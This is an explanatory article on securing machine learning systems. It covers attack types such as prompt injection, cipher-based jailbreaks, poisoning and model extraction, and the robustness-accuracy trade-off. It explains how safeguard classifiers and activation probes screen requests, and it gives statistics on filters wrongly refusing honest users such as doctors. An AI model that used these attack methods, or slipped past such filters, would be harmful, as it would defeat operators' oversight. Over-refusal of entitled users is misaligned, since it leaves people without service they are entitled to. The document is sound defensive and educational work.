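# Protecting AI systems from attack while keeping them available and private

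## What does it mean for an AI system to be secure, available and private?

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with deliberate attempts to make machine learning systems fail, misbehave, leak data or stop running. It covers image classifiers and spam filters as well as large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots and software agents that search, send email and write code for a user. The operator of such a system has to keep attackers from manipulating it, keep it working for the people entitled to use it, and keep private what users type and what the training data contains. Measures that help with one of these duties often hurt another. A filter strict enough to stop most attacks will also stop some honest requests, and operators who want to catch abuse usually store and read what customers write.

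### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security specialists have long sorted their work under three aims, called the CIA triad. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *CIA Triad* takes its wording from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Confidentiality means that only authorised people see information, and it includes protecting personal privacy. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information. Availability means timely and reliable access to information.

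A hospital might give its doctors an assistant, built on a language model, that looks up patients' records and answers questions about them. Confidentiality fails if a receptionist with no part in a patient's care gets the assistant to reveal that patient's psychiatric history. Availability fails if the assistant does not respond when a doctor needs a list of the drugs a patient takes. The US security rule for health data, published in the eCFR (the online text of federal regulations), defines availability as access on demand for an authorised person. Integrity changes most with AI, because it has to cover the system's outputs and actions as well as stored data. For example, hidden text in a scanned referral letter could cause the assistant to leave a penicillin allergy out of its summary. A check on the stored data would find nothing wrong, because the database record is still correct, but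 the doctor would read a false summary.

### What attackers are after

NIST's report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has the most widely usable classification of the threats. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. For predictive systems, which assign a label or a number to an input, it lists three goals, close to the classical triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In an availability breakdown, the attacker deliberately disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker forces the system to work against its purpose and produce output that suits the attacker. In a privacy compromise, the system leaks restricted information, such as training data, the model's internal parameters or documents that the model can look up. The report uses "privacy" where older taxonomies use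 "confidentiality", so a rival who copies a company's model has committed a privacy compromise even if no person's data leaked.

For generative systems, which produce text, images or other content, they add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use. This goal doesn't fit well into the triad. If someone with a valid login gets the hospital's assistant to explain how to make a nerve agent, every patient record stays private, correct and reachable, and the harm falls on people outside the hospital. But because the definition is based on the owner's restrictions rather than on harm, read literally it also covers a pharmacist who rewords a wrongly refused question about fatal doses until she gets an answer.

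Six kinds of attack matter most for the conflicts between security, availability and privacy.

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model produces a wrong output. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have made a road-sign classifier mislabel signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, during training, when an attacker inserts or changes some of the data the model learns from. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content.

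A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help that its rules forbid. For example, a user might write the request in a cipher or a little-used language that the model can process but its safety training did not cover.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts hostile instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often the user. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because they also use the term prompt injection for cases in which the user types the overriding instructions.

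In a *membership inference* attack, the attacker works out whether a given record was in a model's training data. A model fits its training records more closely than other records, so in the simplest version, the attacker concludes that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it falls below a cutoff. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, the attacker can also conclude that the person described in the record has that disease.

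*Model extraction* means sending queries to a model and using the answers to recover details of its design and parameters, or to build a copy that performs about as well. It is often a first step toward other attacks. An attacker with a good copy can develop adversarial examples in private and then use them on the original.

A single attack technique can serve several goals. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four goals, because hidden text in one email could make an assistant stall, give false answers, forward a patient's file or break its owner's rules.

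### Why a patch does not settle it

Ordinary software has had a very similar flaw, and programmers largely fixed it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs the command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately so that the database engine never executes the text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this fix does not work for language models. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and computes what is likely to come next, with no built-in division between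 instruction and data.

Developers can train a model to give priority to the recruiter's text, or mark the CV as untrusted. Both help, but the underlying technology doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of text, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can fix the classical kind, but he argues that with a language model they can only make a successful trick less likely and limit what it achieves.

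The wider reason is that a model's behaviour comes from training, so there is no line of code telling the assistant to obey a hidden sentence that someone could correct. Vassilev's slides, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025), call it meaningless to scan a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), because by themselves they reveal nothing about its behaviour. This slightly overstates the case, since the NIST report of which he is lead author mentions proposals to find planted triggers by studying a model's internals. Still, nothing there resembles the routine of finding a bug, fixing it and shipping the update. More training makes a bad behaviour rarer, but Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that as long as a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it.

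How much weight can that result bear? It establishes that a prompt exists and leaves open what it costs to find one. A hospital may be quite safe in practice from an attack that takes a specialist six months. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar allowance when they write that testing before release can push the difficulty of an attack beyond what most attackers can manage. The result does rule out a guarantee, and they note that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind on which modern cryptography often relies. (The servers and databases around the model are ordinary software, and ordinary patches work there.)

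A second difference is that a password can be checked as right or wrong, while a filter in front of a language model has to estimate from the wording whether the sender of a request means harm, or whether a sentence in a document is an attack. Blocking known phrases does little because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Cleverer detectors are limited too. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, Vassilev and colleagues report that detecting an adversarial example is as hard as building a model that classifies it correctly. They also cite a test in which two researchers got past ten published detection methods. An operator who puts a detector in front of a weak model therefore still has an equally hard problem to solve, and the detector will sometimes block legitimate users.

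### Two ways to lose availability

The familiar loss of availability is an outage, in which the service is down or too slow to use, perhaps because an attacker has flooded it with work. Availability is also lost when the service runs normally but refuses a person who is entitled to use it, a failure that older definitions hardly considered and that uptime figures don't record. For example, a doctor on a night shift might log in without trouble, ask what dose of a sedative would stop a patient's breathing, and be refused because the question resembles one a poisoner might ask.

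Counting the assistant's refusal to answer the doctor as lost availability extends the classical meaning of the term. NIST's glossary entry for *availability*, which gathers official definitions, includes one from a 1989 international standard, "accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity". The doctor is authorised and cannot use the service, so the wording fits, but the setting fits less well. The only definition there that gives causes lists flooded networks and exhausted memory. Those texts also treat authorisation as something granted to a person in advance, whereas the assistant lets the doctor in and then blocks her over the content of one question. NIST's 2025 classification does not cover her case either, because it counts something as an availability breakdown only if someone interferes deliberately, and an overcautious filter can block her without any attacker.

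The extension is reasonable, because she goes without an answer either way and because attackers can cause such refusals on purpose. In an early attack on spam filters, for example, attackers got spam stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate email into the filter's training data. The filter learned to associate everyday words with spam and began to block real mail. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an availability attack, although no mail server stopped working. They do the same with prompt injections that tell a chatbot it may not use its search function.

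The word "entitled" is still hard to apply to dual-use requests, such as a question about whether a software flaw can be exploited, because they serve defenders and attackers alike. Refusing one is a loss of availability if the user is a defender and a success for security if the user is an attacker, and the operator often does not know which.

### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

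A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks requests and answers for misuse. It typically gives each one a score, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. A false positive is a legitimate request that the system blocks, and a false negative is an attack that it lets through. Lowering the threshold without changing the classifier reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

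Some invented figures show how lopsided the exchange can be. Say the hospital's assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 10 are attacks. At a strict threshold the filter catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,990 legitimate requests, which is about 100. At a looser one it catches 6 and wrongly blocks 0.1%, or about 10. The strict setting stops three more attacks a day at the price of some ninety more refusals to staff. And although its false positive rate is only 1%, more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are honest. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of blocked requests that really are attacks is

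*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.001, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, this is about 8%. When attacks are rare, most refusals are justified only if *f* is very small.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks a filter catches against its false positive rate across all threshold settings. Changing the threshold selects a different point on the curve, but raising the whole curve requires a better classifier. The curve also depends on the attacks used to draw it. If an attacker learns how the filter works and rewrites requests to evade it, the filter will catch a smaller share of attacks than the curve shows, while the false positive rate for honest users stays the same.

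### The Pareto front

The same reasoning applies to choosing between whole designs, not just between settings of one filter. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical plot that has accuracy on one axis and adversarial robustness on the other. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when an attacker chooses its inputs. A separate body of research has found that making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy. Each design is a point in the plot's feasible region. A design is Pareto inefficient if another feasible design is better on one axis and no worse on the other, and moving to that other design is a Pareto improvement. Designs with no possible Pareto improvement form the edge of the region, called the Pareto front.

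Suppose design A answers 94% of ordinary questions correctly and 40% of manipulated ones, design B 90% and 55%, and design C 89% and 38%. Nobody should choose C, since A is more accurate on both kinds of question. We can't tell from the plot whether A or B is better overall, because A is more accurate on ordinary questions and B on manipulated ones. Vassilev and colleagues make this point about two dots on their own plot, saying that if the green dot were a new method, nobody could call it an improvement on the red one.

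Choosing between A and B depends on two facts the plot doesn't show: how many questions are manipulated and how much damage wrong answers do. If every wrong answer does equal damage, A is the better choice until about 21% of the questions are manipulated. Above that, B's 15-point advantage on manipulated questions outweighs its 4-point disadvantage on the rest. If a wrong answer under attack does ten times the damage, B becomes the better choice at under 3%. A hospital and a film-recommendation site could therefore both be right to choose different designs.

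Vassilev's slides state that maximising accuracy and robustness together is impossible. The NIST report says only that it may not be possible, and treats fully describing such trade-offs as an open research problem. The report's wording is safer because, in practice, engineers can only draw the trade-off front through designs that someone has built and measured, and a new method can push it outward. To show that a method has done so, its developers must measure both properties on the same system. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this for every new defence, even though it makes testing more demanding.

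## Does making a model harder to fool make it less accurate?

With the methods available so far, making a model harder to fool usually makes it less accurate. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers have measured both properties on the same models for years. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network labelled 92.2% of new photographs correctly, but 0% once an attacker could shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, a change of about 3% that people hardly notice. A network trained to resist this attack labelled 41.9% correctly under attack (its robust accuracy), but only 79.6% without one (its clean accuracy). Researchers disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable or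 comes from current training methods.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. In adversarial training, the developer lowers the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ]

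Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *L* is the loss, and E is the average over the examples. The attacker's change to the input is *δ*, and *ε* is the largest change allowed.

In the inner step, the maximum, the training program acts as the attacker. It starts from a copy of the image with a little random noise, works out which way each colour value must move to raise the loss, takes a small step that way, trims any change larger than *ε* back to *ε*, and repeats. In the outer step, the minimum, the program adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting image. It has to search again after every adjustment, because the worst change for the old parameters may be harmless to the new ones.

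The search slows training. With ten inner steps, each adjustment takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the slowdown is typically more than tenfold. Developers can avoid much of this by using faster variants of the method. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists two from 2019 with robust accuracies of 41.5% and 44.8%, compared with 44.0% for the original method on the same architecture.

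The loss of clean accuracy is harder to avoid, and it grows with *ε*. Tsipras and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 89.6% when they trained against changes of 2 steps, 86.5% at 4 steps and 79.6% at 8. Mixing unaltered images into the training at 8 steps raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but cut robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. But they also found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the altered images worked like extra data. The benefit disappeared as they added real examples.

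All these figures are for small changes spread over the whole image. Stickers on a road sign change a few patches greatly, so they fall outside the limit, and a high score does not guarantee safety against them.

### TRADES and its weight

Zhang and colleagues turned the balance between the two accuracies into a setting that a developer can choose. They divide the errors that a classifier makes under attack into two groups. Some inputs it gets wrong anyway. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between two labels that a small change carries them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each group:

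min over *θ* of E[ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + (1/*λ*) · max *L*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) ]

The network's output on the original image is *f*(*x*), and *x*′ is the version within *ε* that changes this output most. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises any difference between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′). The second term does not use the correct label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

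The weight 1/*λ* sets how much the penalty counts. When it is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. When it is enormous, the best solution is a network that gives every image the same answer, so attacks can't change its output, but it is useless for classifying images.

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 took robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and then 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% and then 81.7%. As the weight rose, each point of clean accuracy lost bought steadily less robust accuracy. The step from 0.1 to 0.2 gained 11.2 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy. If all errors do equal damage, that step reduces total damage when more than about 14% of inputs are manipulated. The step from 4 to 5 lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy and gained only 0.4 points of robust accuracy, hardly more than the variation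 between training runs. It reduces total damage only if more than about three quarters of inputs are manipulated, and few operators face a share anywhere near that high. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task.

### A task where the loss is certain

These experiments don't rule out a better method that avoids the loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task where no method can avoid it. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature equals the label with probability *p*, say 0.95, and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also *n* weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean *ηy* and standard deviation 1, where *η* is tiny.

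With *n* = 10,000 and *η* = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all *n* weak features has a standard deviation of just 1/√*n* = 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time, so an accurate classifier will rely on this average.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2*η* = 0.06 can shift all the weak features toward the wrong label, making their average indistinguishable from that of the opposite class. A classifier that uses only the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is safe because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

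The resulting bound holds for every possible classifier. Let *d* be the share of unaltered inputs that it gets wrong, *A* its error rate when the strong feature agrees with the label, and *B* its error rate when the strong feature disagrees. Then

*d* = *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*.

Consider an attacked input whose strong feature agrees with its label. It looks exactly like an unaltered input of the opposite class whose strong feature disagrees. The classifier can label the attacked input correctly only by giving the answer that would be an error on its double, and it does so with probability *B*. By the same reasoning, it is right with probability *A* on attacked inputs whose strong feature disagrees. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

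*pB* + (1 − *p*)*A* ≤ *d* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

We can check the inequality by multiplying the equation for *d* by *p*/(1 − *p*). This gives *pB* + *p*²*A*/(1 − *p*), and *p*²/(1 − *p*) is at least 1 − *p* whenever *p* is at least one half.

With *p* = 0.95, the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is 19. A classifier with a clean error of 1% (*d* = 0.01) can therefore reach at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with a clean error of 4% can reach at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% thus lowers the best possible robust accuracy from 95% to 19%. More training data would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the task itself.

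It is unclear how much this example tells us about photographs. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in it does not produce proper adversarial examples. The objection has some force, because once the weak features have moved, the evidence favours the other label, and even an observer who knew all the probabilities would nearly always choose it. In a photograph, a cat with slightly altered pixels is still plainly a cat. Tsipras and colleagues partly answer the objection by noting that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. A model that has to give up those features will lose accuracy even if a perfect classifier exists.

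### Are real images like that?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the trade-off is not inherent in real images, because images from different classes differ by more than the usual attack can change them. They measured the distance from each image in four sets to the nearest image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any single colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack can move an image by only 0.031. The other sets gave similar results after the team removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images from two of them.

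They then prove that if all classes are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than *r*. It picks the class nearest to the input. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2*r* from every other. After a change smaller than *r*, it is less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the rest, so the answer stays the same. For CIFAR-10, the measured gap would give an *r* of about 0.106, over three times the size of the usual attack.

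Building this classifier requires the location of every possible picture of a cat, including those nobody has taken. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, not the full range of images. This limitation is more serious than they allow, because a sample from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though the trade-off in that task is certain. With 10,000 weak features, two random draws from it almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attack changes each feature by at most 0.06. Wide gaps between sampled images are therefore weak evidence that a model can be both accurate and hard to fool.

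Their training experiments are better evidence. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on about 93% of its training images but on only 44% of new ones, and this kind of gap also makes membership inference easier. The network could clearly be accurate and robust on images it had seen, but it hadn't learned a rule that carried over to new ones. The team then added dropout, a routine technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES improved both clean accuracy, from 91.9% to 94.1%, and robust accuracy, from 54.4% to 62.4%. The ordinary network was still more accurate on clean images, at 96.7%.

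*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent in some tasks. Yang and colleagues showed that some of the accuracy lost on standard image datasets came from the training methods of the time. Nobody has yet shown how much accuracy on unaltered real photographs the best possible robust classifier would have to give up.

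### What the leaderboard shows

Later leaderboard results partly support Yang and colleagues. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, the top entry for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 was a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

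The table lists it with some other CIFAR-10 entries from the same leaderboard. One of them, from *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
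| Mixed accurate and robust networks | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| Top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Between 2018 and 2024, the best robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points and its accompanying clean accuracy by more than 6, so at least some of the early losses were avoidable. Much of the gain came with larger networks and more training data. The top entry uses a very large network and 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training photographs. Choosing among the best models still involves a tradeoff, since the mixed model is 1.6 points more accurate than the top entry on clean images but 5.7 points less accurate under attack.

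How much accuracy a robust model still loses depends on which undefended model it is compared with. The top entry in the table has a clean accuracy only 1.1 points below that of the undefended network listed there, but that network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The top entry is 5.8 points below the best undefended result that Bunzel found for CIFAR-10, which is 99.5%. The fair comparison would be with an undefended network of the same design, but Bunzel found no published figure for one.

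The losses are larger on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Bunzel compared all 30 robust models with undefended networks of the same basic architecture. The robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate, even though the attack they had to resist was half the size, at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average loss was 14.0 points for the ten models with an exact match. Both averages include older and weaker defences, so they overstate the loss from the best current ones. The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 75.2% and a robust accuracy of 42.7%.

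### Randomized smoothing

Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is only an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% for TRADES under their own attack, and AutoAttack lowered it to 53.1%. Another entry on RobustBench fell from 71.3% under AutoAttack to 64.2% under a stronger test. Calculating the exact robust accuracy of a large network is generally infeasible, so defences with a guarantee provide a proven lower limit.

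Randomized smoothing is one such defence. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the winning label takes a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, with *p* above one half. Then no change to the input of length less than

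*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies, so it is 1.28 for *p* = 0.9 and 2.33 for *p* = 0.99.

The guarantee works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the network's boundary between two labels is a flat surface perpendicular to the shift. A change of length *s* then reduces the winning label's share from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *s*/*σ*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below *z* standard deviations. This share stays above one half as long as *s* is less than *R*. The guarantee holds regardless of how the network works or how clever the attacker is.

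The noise lowers accuracy because it hides detail that the network needs. With *σ* = 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a winner with 99% of the votes is safe against changes up to a length of 0.58. But an attacker who shifts all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74. To cover that with the same share of votes, the operator would need *σ* of about 0.75, and noise that strong leaves little of a small photograph to recognise. Guarantees from methods other than smoothing also lower accuracy. One such CIFAR-10 model, which RobustBench marks as verifiably robust, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of only 44.7%.

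Smoothing also slows down every answer, because the operator has to estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies. If all 100 copies in a sample agree, the operator can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.933, which guarantees a radius of 1.5*σ*. Extending the radius to 3.8*σ* at the same confidence requires about 100,000 copies that all agree. The network then has to run about 100,000 times for one image, while an adversarially trained network runs once.

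## How often do misuse filters block legitimate requests?

Besides adversarial training, which changes the model itself, operators of large language models use safeguard classifiers, which check the model's inputs and outputs. A classifier meant to block only help with weapons of mass destruction can block as few as one request in 2,000, while a broad one can block nearly every question about biology. Both kinds have guarded models from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, and many of the figures are Anthropic's own measurements.

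### From request to block

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for its Fable models, explains that the classifier checks everything the model takes in, which includes attached files, search results and saved memories as well as the user's latest message. A student's request may be blocked because of a paragraph she hasn't read yet in a textbook chapter she uploaded.

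In a typical design, the classifier scores the request before the model starts to answer, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens (words and word fragments) as the model writes it. If any score passes the threshold, the system intervenes. The classifier scores a long answer many times, and one mistaken high score is enough to cut the answer off.

When a filter is triggered, the system can refuse outright, stop partway through the answer, or hand the request to a weaker model. In Anthropic's own apps, the Fable models hand the request to a less capable Claude model by default. The user is notified, and the weaker model stays on for the rest of the conversation. A user who switches back may set off the filter again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal unless they have set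 up a fallback, and they may have to pay for the refusal. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter and two others block before any output. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters, and says these categories have the lowest false positive rates.

A weaker model's answer is usually better than none, but the user still loses access to the model she chose.

Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, so it can refuse without a classifier. A test of the model alone can therefore give a very different refusal rate from a test of the whole system.

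### Why most blocks hit honest users

Suppose attacks are ten times rarer than in the hospital example, at 100 per million exchanges, and the classifier again catches 90% of them. The table shows the results at three false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Honest exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 90 | about 2% |
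| 0.05% | about 500 | 90 | about 15% |
| 0.009% | about 90 | 90 | 50% |

The first two rates are close to figures that Anthropic has published for two generations of its classifiers. A classifier with the second rate blocks about 3,300 fewer honest exchanges per million than one with the first, but about 85% of its blocks are still mistakes. If every exchange came from a different person, an operator who banned everyone this classifier blocked would ban more than five honest people for each attacker. For half of its blocks to be correct, the classifier could block only about one honest exchange in 11,000.

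An operator can't tell from its logs how many attacks it receives, because an attack that the classifier misses isn't flagged. If 10 exchanges in a million were harmful and the classifier caught nine, a false positive rate of 0.05% would mean it also blocked about 500 legitimate exchanges, so fewer than 2% of its blocks would be correct.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, that target content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what is allowed, such as a recipe for mustard, and what is forbidden, such as a recipe for mustard gas. Anthropic used a Claude model to write many sample requests and answers of both kinds, varied their language and style, and trained the classifiers on the results. Anthropic also added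 harmless queries from a contractor to limit false positives.

An early prototype was secure, but it refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. In a programme that offered rewards for breaking it, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, which here means a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

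Anthropic then tested a revised version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Compute use rose by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a difference of about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. When Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, the system held for five days before one participant found a universal jailbreak. Participants could keep adjusting their prompts, whereas the automated test used a fixed set.

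### Escalating instead of refusing

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system, which covers the same kinds of weapons. The team first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with a single *exchange classifier*, which scores an answer together with the question that led to it. Some harmful answers are recognisable only in that context. The exchange classifier took 50% more computation to run than the old pair, so the team looked for ways to use it less.

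The solution was a cascade in which a small classifier scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade uses about 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. Newer models and other engineering improvements reduced the total to less than a fifth of the compute used by the original exchange classifier.

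The cascade also eases the trade-off between missed attacks and wrongful refusals. Lowering the first stage's threshold mostly adds computing time, because a false alarm there only leads to a second check.

For example, say the first stage escalates 99% of attacks and 5.5% of honest exchanges, and the second stage blocks 91% of the attacks it receives and 0.9% of the honest exchanges. Multiplying the stages gives

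attacks caught: 0.99 × 0.91 ≈ 90%

honest exchanges blocked: 0.055 × 0.009 ≈ 0.05%.

Out of a million honest exchanges, 55,000 get a second check and about 54,500 of those go through. If the first stage refused flagged exchanges outright, it would block all 55,000. An attack the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the first stage needs a low threshold for escalation. The second stage also has to be accurate. Escalation makes it practical to use an accurate classifier there, but two poor classifiers in a row would still release attacks or block honest users.

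Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses two stages, starting with a fast classifier that checks only for high-risk topics such as biology.

### Probes on the model's own activations

In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The probe turns them into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

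*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

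Training such a probe without creating false positives takes some care. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token, before the exchange is over. Two conversations may open with the same harmless chemistry, and only one may go on to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of one half throughout the shared opening. The team therefore weighted the error at each position *t* by

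exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/*τ*),

where *z*ₜ is the probe's score before σ, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange, and *τ* controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. A position with a low score has almost no weight, so training doesn't punish the probe for rating the harmless opening as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation has a large weight, and training corrects it strongly. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps one odd token from setting off a block.

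On a set of about 7,000 earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe did nearly as well as the large classifier. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, even though the team had set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Filters with the same overall refusal rate can therefore differ considerably in how often they flag harmless scientific requests.

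For every escalated exchange, the final system combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in shadow deployment, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic to the second-stage classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

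### How much better is the second generation?

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of this work, presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. But the first figure is the increase in refusals that the classifiers caused in a sample of conversations, while the second is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any it was right to flag. Cunningham and colleagues also measured refusals on production traffic for their own version of the older design, which gives a better comparison. "High-risk" in the table means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

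| System | Production traffic refused | High-risk attacks found per million attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Probe with classifier | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

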